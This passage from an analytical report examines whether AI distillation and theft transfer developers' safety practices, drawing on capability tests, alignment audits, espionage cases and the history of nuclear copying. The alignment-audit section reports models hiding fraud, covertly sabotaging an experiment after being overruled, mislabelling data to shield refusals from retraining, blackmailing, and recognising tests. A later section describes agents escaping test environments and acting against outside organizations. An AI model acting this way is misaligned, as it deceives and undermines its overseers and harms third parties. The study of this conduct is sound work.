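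If classifiers were the main cause, the accused companies' models would probably also be further behind in hacking than in other areas. GLM-5.2 seems to be less far behind in hacking. CAISI found that it matched a model released six months earlier in overall ability, but one released only four months earlier in hacking. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, but it was only about five months behind on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. These comparisons are imperfect because the DeepSeek one combines results from two testers, Anthropic may have blocked fewer requests when these companies were collecting data, and neither comparison covers Kimi K3.

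Another possibility is that the accused companies' models are worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap more to difficulty sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks than to a lack of basic security knowledge. That could still fit the withheld-answers hypothesis, because a classifier should block a full record of a successful attack. But the same weakness appears in harmless work. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on a set of science problems they were only five points apart. Anthropic has no reason to block people from translating programs, so something else must explain the PortBench gap. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked closest to American models on the benchmarks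 DeepSeek had chosen to report.

GLM-5.2's results allow a more direct comparison, and they are mixed. Its score was 69% of Claude Opus 4.8's on PortBench but only 56% on ExploitBench, as we would expect if Claude's hacking answers were harder to copy than its programming answers. However, its score was just over half of GPT-5.5's on both benchmarks. Comparing ratios across different benchmarks is also a crude measure.

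Anthropic's classifiers also cover biology, so a Claude-trained model might be weak there too. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) gave Kimi K3 a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, and it got 88.9% right, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's older GPT-4o. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since a model can learn textbook biology in pre-training, while writing an exploit takes practice.

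Moonshot also seems to have had hacking material from elsewhere, since ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed such data and practice tasks when training Kimi K3.1 Pro. Classifiers may well have weakened Kimi K3's hacking ability somewhat, but its lag in general ability explains more of its results. Anthropic is well placed to measure the classifiers' effect because it can turn off its own. It could train two copies of the same student model on Claude's answers, one with the normally blocked hacking answers included and one without, and compare their exploits.

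### The missing control

Measuring how copying affects safety is as hard as measuring how it affects capability, because no outsider has the same model trained with and without a rival's outputs. The tests compare possibly distilled Chinese models with American models that also differ from them in several other ways.

Unlike Anthropic, the Chinese developers published their models' weights, which weakens safeguards whether or not a developer copied anything. Testing an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss in the same way would help show whether publishing the weights or copying explains the results. If gpt-oss also answered many more biology questions than Claude did with its classifiers on, publishing the weights would be the more likely explanation.

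The developers also differ in how much work they put into safety. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and could match published safety results to only 31 of them. Only nine of those had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but if they did little testing, their models would probably have weak safeguards even if they had never prompted Claude.

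The nine companies are the six accused ones plus ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which the September advisory does not name. Comparing the two groups would at least hold the country and its regulations constant, although the other three might also have distilled American models without getting caught.

The official tests are poorly suited to showing whether the companies that copied more have less safe models, because they concentrate on Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba and MiniMax than to DeepSeek or Moonshot, and gives no figure for Z.ai.

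The differences among the tested models suggest that copying alone doesn't explain how they perform. All the developers have been accused of distillation, yet GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better and answered fewer biology questions than the other Chinese models tested alongside it. The developers' own safety training presumably accounts for some of these differences.

### Alignment audits

Alignment audits look for misalignment, which refusal tests reveal little about. Auditors give a model a simulated job and watch what it does when it has a motive or an opportunity to misbehave.

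*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison. It ran each model 20 times in each of two long scenarios and used GPT-5.5 to classify the results. Two of its five authors work at Anthropic.

In the first scenario, the founder of a failing startup has paid himself $35,000 and asks an AI agent to tidy up the company's files. The researchers counted the runs in which the model altered or created company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. In the second, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers have overruled it. The researchers counted how often the agent secretly changed the experiment and how often it interfered without permission but told the team.

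In a third, shorter test, the model had to label a record of another AI refusing an instruction. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that an accurate label would help train such refusals out of future models, then measured how often it gave the wrong label.

| Model | Altered records | Interfered secretly | Interfered openly | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12.2% |
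| Kimi K2.6 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 74.4% |

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models refused to hide fraud much less often than Claude, but they were not unusual, since Grok 4.3 altered the records in 19 runs and GPT-5.4 in 17. Claude was the worst at labelling, and Gemini was the only model that often interfered in secret. No country's models were generally better aligned in these tests.

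The table also gives some indication of what distillation transfers. Anthropic says both DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but on the fraud and labelling tests their models behave much more like GPT-5.5 than like Claude. They seem to have picked up neither Claude's reluctance to tamper with records nor its willingness to give a false label in defence of a refusal. This fits the expectation that a rival's model trained on Claude's outputs would pick up little of Claude's character. The evidence is thin. Lynch and colleagues looked for situations that produced failures, developed the fraud scenario largely on a Claude model and an older GPT model, and chose records for the labelling test that touched on things Claude cares about. They warn against using the results to rank models.

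Agarwal ran a smaller, one-person audit of Kimi K3 itself, using a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone. Kimi K3 resorted to blackmail in 4 of 100 runs when Moonshot hosted it, and in 22 to 26% of runs when another company ran the published weights with step-by-step reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never blackmailed anyone, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 98% of runs. Kimi K3 never misbehaved in two other scenarios, which tested whether it would leak information or let someone die.

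The blackmail figures are hard to interpret because Kimi K3 usually identified the scenario as a test. Agarwal read 100 of its reasoning records and found that it did so in all of them. In 53, it also mentioned Anthropic, which had published the original version. Recognizing the test may have made the model behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it concluded that nobody would get hurt.

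Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The concern is fair, but it applies to any model that can tell when it is being tested, including American ones.

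### When originators' own models broke out of tests

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American research company, said that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment developed by UK AISI. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model".

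OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported in the preceding weeks that their own models had escaped from test environments, and those models went on to hack outside organizations. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open-weight models, fought off an attack by OpenAI's models with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. Kimi K3 did not try to break into anyone else's website, so its behavior is not a clear example of a copied model lacking the originator's safety training.

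On July 28, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a hacking test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

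UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Still, the models came from the two companies whose safety practices the recipients supposedly fail to inherit, and the models' remaining training did not stop them.

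The tests don't show that Kimi K3 is better behaved than Mythos 5, because the two models were tested differently and Mythos 5 is probably a much more capable hacker. But a breakout is not a sign that a model was copied. The originators do have an advantage after a breakout because they can still correct or withdraw the model, whereas Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights by the time Frontier Security announced its finding.

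## Stolen methods, and whether safety is harder to copy than capability

Stealing a training method does not transfer any of the originator's safe behaviour, because the recipient has to train its own model and decide what that model should refuse. A student model distilled from Claude might pick up some of Claude's honesty about failed tests, but a model built with one of Anthropic's methods can be trained without any text Claude wrote.

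Stolen safety-training methods would help make the recipient's model safer if the recipient used them. A stolen capability method could also help a little if the recipient wanted the model to refuse harmful requests, because a technique that makes reinforcement learning more efficient works as well for training refusals as for training a model to write working code.

### What an algorithmic secret is worth

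In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

A few lines can be worth that much because they apply to every chip the recipient owns. Researchers express this as effective compute, the amount of computing that the old methods would have needed for the same result:

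Effective compute = efficiency gain × computing actually used

Suppose a recipient with 10,000 chips copies a method that triples training efficiency. Three months of training on those chips now produces as good a model as three months on 30,000 chips would have before. A $150 million training run now costs $50 million, so the method saves the recipient $100 million on its first use. The recipient could also spend the full $150 million and get a better model.

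How much time the stolen method is worth depends on how fast everyone else is improving. If the field's training efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, a threefold gain is worth log 3 / log r years of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 for r, which makes the method worth nearly six months. Its 80% range for r is 2 to 50, so the method could be worth anywhere from three months to a year and a half.

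Other estimates vary just as widely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, cites a threefold yearly gain for language models between 2012 and 2023. Amodei estimated a yearly gain of about fourfold in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only a 1.6-fold gain when training data and model size are held fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. Of these measures, this is the closest to what a copier does, and some of the gain may itself come from copying.

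| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of a threefold method |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 28 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 3 times | 12 months |
| Amodei | 4 times | 9.5 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 6 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 3 months |

The faster the field moves, the less time a single theft saves, because the recipient would soon have found or read about something equally good. But if a spy keeps stealing, a year's methods are worth a year of the field's progress at any rate in the table.

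A thief with few chips may gain less than these figures suggest. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that without growth in computing, much of the apparent progress from such methods would not have happened. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gains come from better training data, which a few lines of code don't contain.

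One method also doesn't make up for a large shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A method that made computing three times as effective would reduce a tenfold gap to a bit more than threefold, and only until the originator found a new method or copied one in return.

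Stolen methods keep their value longer than stolen weights. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that a stolen GPT-4 would matter little in a few years, while the methods companies are developing now will go into much more powerful systems. Methods are also harder to guard, because weights sit on servers while a method can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a method, and the experts they consulted thought human sources were a highly feasible route even for the weakest adversaries.

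### Knowledge that people can't write down

Studies of older technologies suggest that not everyone who obtains a valuable secret can use it, even if it fits into a few lines.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Montgomery cites his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) for it in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual and most riders couldn't explain.

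In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in physics by following the spread of a new kind of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The laser was fairly cheap, and someone who had built a simple version before could build another in a few days. The inventors had published papers about it. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but Collins found nobody who had succeeded. The laboratories that built a working laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or taken on someone from one.

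One thing the papers left out was the length of the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people working from the circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser didn't work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode in a metal frame.

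Scientists with working lasers often couldn't have told a visitor what mattered, because they didn't know. One had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a recipient found impossibly difficult. An American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes, and they worked perfectly well.

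Some of what the papers left out was secret rather than tacit. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information. The trick with the wire is easy to write down once noticed. A lot of so-called tacit knowledge may be like this, and a spy or a new employee can get it quickly by asking the right question.

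MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked the same question about nuclear weapons in a 1995 study, which MacKenzie reprints in *Knowing Machines*. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Three years later his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000, and most of their hardest problems were practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

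MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on their judgement of which results to trust. One had tried to put it all into a classified textbook and failed. A new designer with a relevant background in physics needed about five years to become useful.

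The best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. These times overstate the difficulty of design, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. The interviews with bomb designers need some discounting too, since many of the designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to say that calculation wasn't enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede both points, but add that the few designers who favoured a ban agreed that design requires judgement.

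It is easy to overestimate how much missing know-how slows a copier. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets could not build a bomb in under a decade even with complete blueprints. They tested one the following year, so missing know-how had delayed them, but far less than Groves assumed.

### What capability work and safety work leave unwritten

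Both kinds of work at an AI company produce documents and code, and both depend on things that neither contains.

| | Written down | Mostly in people's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training code, data recipes, the settings for a run | Working out why a huge run has gone wrong; knowing which small experiments will hold up at full scale |
| Safety | Specifications of how a model should behave, test suites, release policies | Guessing how people will misuse the next model; sensing which odd result deserves a week's work; being willing to delay a release |

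People who argue that safety is harder to copy usually start with the judgment behind safety work. A rival can run a published set of questions about dangerous pathogens, but someone at the originator had to decide which questions mattered. That work is called threat modelling, and it will require different questions next year. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, likewise learn from experience when a slightly strange answer points to a worse problem.

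Documents also tend to leave out the reasons for design choices. Montgomery notes that the centrifuge designs A. Q. Khan stole for Pakistan's nuclear programme didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Pakistan's version took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed a simpler design themselves. A stolen training recipe could have the same problem. If one line discards a certain kind of data without explanation, the recipient can't tell whether it is there to save time or because an earlier model learned to cheat from that data, and an engineer in a hurry might well delete it.

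Written safety methods are easier to copy than written capability methods, because companies guard their training recipes but publish much of their safety work. Amodei says that Anthropic published its research on the inner workings of models so that others could benefit. He also says that other companies adopted policies like its responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter protections to more dangerous capabilities, within months. Rivals can get this published work without stealing it, so the claim that safety is harder to copy can only apply to knowledge that isn't written down.

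### Does the asymmetry hold?

The need for tacit knowledge also slows the theft of capability. If a company copies a training recipe but can't work out why its largest run keeps failing, it ends up with a poor and therefore less dangerous model. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still need trial and error despite what they learn from rivals.

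Still, AI capability seems to spread more easily than lasers or bombs did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Rivals get much of what they need from learning that something works, because they then know where to spend their effort. Software can also be copied exactly, whereas cast explosives vary from one workshop to another.

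Nobody seems to have timed the spread of safety skills like this. A useful study would measure how long a capable company takes to build a red team as good as Anthropic's, starting from the published papers. Without such evidence, the claim that safety know-how spreads more slowly than capability know-how is plausible but untested.

Hiring is the obvious way around the problem, and it can move both kinds of knowledge. Four of the twelve links through which Collins's laser builders got what they needed involved a person moving for a long period. Anthropic also began with people moving, when Amodei and the other founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. The founders brought a good understanding of how models improve with more computing, and a conviction that OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously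 enough.

A rival that hires to catch up will probably be choosier. It will look for people who can keep a large training run going, and it may not think to recruit someone who once argued for stopping one. Even if it does, that person's skill may not transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that judgement about weapons belonged to a group, in which senior designers reviewed their juniors' work and nothing went into production without extensive review. A red-teamer is useful only where managers will hold back a model because of what the red-teamer finds, whereas any lab can use an engineer who can fix a failing run.

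That points to a weakness in calling all of this tacit knowledge. Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe, and so missed the chance to release it before ChatGPT. Amodei says the delay had commercial costs but "set the culture of the company". Any rival already knows how to delay a release, but most would rather not. If a recipient lacks this part of the originator's safety practice, the cause is its priorities, which better documents or recruiting wouldn't change.

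### Failures that show and failures that stay hidden

The better argument that safety is harder to copy than capability is that failures to copy it can take longer to notice. A recipient finds out quickly if it has failed to copy a capability, but it may not find out for years that it has failed to copy some of the originator's safety practices.

Collins chose to study lasers partly because success was so easy to recognize. The laser either worked or it didn't. Nuclear tests were nearly as clear, so Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could hardly have overlooked its early mistakes. In 1953 it tested a new type of bomb, which failed so badly that the tower holding it was still standing afterwards. Another failure and a disappointing hydrogen bomb followed before Livermore had a success in 1955.

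A company that has misunderstood a stolen training method is in a similar position. Its model scores 70% on a coding benchmark when the originator's scores 80%, and the engineers keep working until the gap closes. They don't need to know at the start what they are missing, because they can see from the score when they have found it.

Suppose the company has also missed some precaution, and its model therefore does something disastrous in one conversation in a million. A safety test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of catching this. To have a 95% chance, the company would need about three million prompts. A service with a million conversations a day would run into the problem about once a day, but by then real people are being harmed. Amodei likewise says that nobody truly knows what Anthropic's own models can do until a million people are using them.

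A weapons designer quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi had a similar worry. Several calculations might all match the test results, and one of them could still be completely wrong in other circumstances, "and you don't know what those circumstances are". Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example from AI, since it looked safe until FAR.AI tried a simple bypass.

Safety failures aren't always harder to detect than capability failures. A company can measure in an afternoon how often its model refuses crude requests, and it can overestimate a model that does well on benchmarks but badly at real work. But paying customers soon notice bad work and complain. The victim of a phishing campaign or a pathogen usually isn't a customer of the company whose model helped, and may never learn that a model was involved.

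Originators have the same blind spots, as the breakouts during testing in the summer of 2026 showed. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers has a chance of finding a hidden failure once it starts causing harm. A recipient that instead publishes its model's weights may not find the failure even then.

### Learning by building

A related argument is that a developer who builds capability one step at a time also learns how it fails, while a developer who copies it does not. Amodei says that if Anthropic is worried someone will do something terrible with model six, it monitors model five in the hope of seeing early signs. A rival that goes straight from its own model three to a copy of model six would miss those signs.

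The argument is strongest for stolen weights. The thief has the finished model but has seen none of the failed runs, embarrassing early versions or fixes. Distillation skips less of the development process. A student model learns good reasoning from its teacher, but Epoch AI notes that a company that wants broad reasoning ability still has to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning. The model might learn to cheat during that training, and attentive engineers might catch it.

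Stolen methods let the recipient skip the least work. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, said that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments even with Fuchs's information. An AI company with a stolen recipe likewise has to train a model, watch what happens and fix it. At Epoch AI's best guess, a threefold gain moves the recipient ahead by about six months of progress, perhaps one generation of models. Originators sometimes make bigger jumps on their own. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as large as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks, and the companies that invented them had no earlier reasoning model to learn from.

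Building something also doesn't guarantee understanding it, as the scientist with four theories of one laser shows. A developer learns from model five only if somebody looks for the warning signs, has time to follow them up and can persuade the company to act. An originator racing to release model six may do this badly, and a careful copier could do it better, particularly if the originator has published what went wrong.

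Britain's bomb is an example of a copier being more careful than the originator. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish the assembly in flight. They then worried that the bomb might start a chain reaction during this assembly, and in September 1950 their leader, William Penney, decided to change the design at the centre of the bomb. The team had wanted the reassurance of copying a bomb that was known to work, but gave that up two years before its first test because its own people had thought about what could go wrong.

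## Espionage and leak cases and what was taken

Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the American atomic bomb design, worked on the American project. An insider also committed the best-documented theft from an AI company, though far less skillfully.

### Google's supercomputing files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that prosecutors told the jury he copied internal documents into Apple's note-taking app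 and turned the notes into PDFs.

The files described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says they covered the hardware and the software platform that let Google's data centres train large models, as well as chip blueprints meant to make Google less dependent on Nvidia. The files didn't cover how a model behaves, so they contained no safety training for a recipient to keep or discard.

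In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The court had scheduled sentencing for September 1. By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

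Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. There is no public sign that his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, ever built one. The US still sanctioned the company in October, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related investment vehicles. China Money Network describes the law as covering foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the government didn't need the link to Beijing that Chhabria had found unproved.

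### Engineers who change employers

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees to get trade secrets such as source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Brittain (2026) reports in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* that xAI also had not alleged that any of them used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

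xAI tried again with a narrower case about one senior engineer, Xuechen Li. It argued that OpenAI wanted information about Grok's development and about advanced training techniques, according to Konduparty (2026). OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets. In June Lin dismissed this version permanently. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew that Li might have.

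That ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li took anything. xAI has sued Li separately, and the FBI has been pursuing a criminal case. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, points out that anything Li says in the civil suit could be used in the criminal case, while staying silent could count against Li in the civil suit. The facts may take a long time to come out.

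This is the only case here in which a developer has gone to court over training methods. FAR.AI found xAI's Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so if xAI's allegations were true, the secrets would have gone from the developer with weaker safeguards to the one with stronger safeguards, the reverse of the usual picture.

Courts will probably see very little of what moves between companies this way. Lin held that asking a new hire about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Much of what good engineers know about training models is also general skill, which they are free to use anywhere.

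### Break-ins and borrowed access

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Nobody has reported what happened to the material. A forum like this could be more useful to a rival than its size suggests, because engineers' conversations contain some of the know-how that finished documents leave out. The conversations might also have covered safety problems, but no public account mentions any.

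Another break-in, in September 2026, was a security test. Three researchers in India, from a small firm called Hacktron, got into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They reached OpenAI's private code, International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports. There is no sign that any of it went to a competitor. But if three people could do this with a commercially available model, a well-funded spy agency could presumably get at least as far.

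In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at its data-labelling suppliers who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody took weights or customer data.

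A Bloomberg report, retold in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), may describe the same incident. In that account, a group guessed where Mythos was online. The group used one member's access as a contractor and information about Anthropic's other models from a breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data.

Mythos Preview was running without its blocking biology classifiers during those two weeks because Anthropic had switched them off by mistake. The contractors therefore had a frontier model's capability without one of the originator's main safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used for about 133 million exchanges. The same setting stopped the system from recording suspicious requests. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and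 found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the suppliers.

### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights had already spread widely. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Stanford researchers, who had authorized access, spent under $600 to turn the smallest version into a passable assistant by training it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Anyone with the leaked weights could do the same. That July Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

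The leaked LLaMA models were pretrained models that Meta had not trained to refuse requests, so the leak did not remove any refusal training. Meta's main protection was choosing who could have the weights, and the leak took that choice away.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people soon noticed that it behaved like the private models of the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch did not demand its removal and joked that the uploader might consider giving credit. The model had been trained to follow instructions, so the leaked copy retained any refusals it had learned. Hobbyists then made many altered versions.

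In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. A clearer theft happened in October 2022 at NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images. Intruders broke into its code repositories, and its software and the weights of its image generator appeared on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists built other image models from those weights.

### What the thieves took

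| Kind of secret | Case | How well established | Safety material included? | Did anyone visibly gain capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and infrastructure designs | Ding and Google | Proved in court, under appeal | None reported | No |
| Source code | Hacktron and OpenAI | Reported as a security test | Not known | No |
| Source code and training methods | xAI's claims about Li and OpenAI | Alleged; OpenAI denies it, and the court dismissed the suit | None reported | No |
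| Internal technical discussions | OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Disclosed to staff, then reported in the press | Not known | No |
| Training data | Mercor | Reported in the press | Not known | No, though it reportedly helped a group reach Mythos |
| Weights | LLaMA | Copies spread publicly | No refusals to include | Yes, hobbyists and small developers |
| Weights | Mistral's "miqu" | Admitted by Mistral | Any trained refusals | Yes, hobbyists |
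| Weights and source code | NovelAI | Admitted by NovelAI | None reported | Yes, hobbyists |
| Use of a model, with no copy | Mythos Preview | Admitted by Anthropic | Trained refusals, but no biology classifiers | No |

Nobody has reported that a thief went looking for safety material, but this is only weak evidence that thieves don't want it, because prosecutors and companies go to court over secrets with commercial value, and much safety work is already public. If Ding's files had included a test for dangerous biology, it might never have come up at trial.

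The table is a better guide to what makes capability spread. In all three cases with a visible gain, someone put the weights online. The people who gained were mostly hobbyists and small developers, who had started with little capability. Chip designs and source code take much longer to turn into a model. A large rival might gain from a stolen method without outsiders being able to tell.

None of these cases shows a rival using stolen material to build a frontier model with worse safeguards than the original. They are consistent with the concern that stolen capability spreads without the originator's safety practices, but demonstrating it requires other evidence, such as the experiments on removing refusals.

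No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading developer's best closed model. The LLaMA leak comes closest, since LLaMA was Meta's best language model at the time, but Meta was already sending it to outside researchers.

One reason may be size. Ding's two thousand pages would fit on a memory stick, while a trillion-weight model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment. A thief limited to one megabyte a second would need almost 12 days to copy that model, which gives defenders time to notice. The limit doesn't help if the weights are also stored somewhere less secure. *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, mentions that developers have sometimes kept weights on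 researchers' laptops.

### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of how well developers protect their weights uses the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees, and estimates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level corresponds to one of these classes.

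| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
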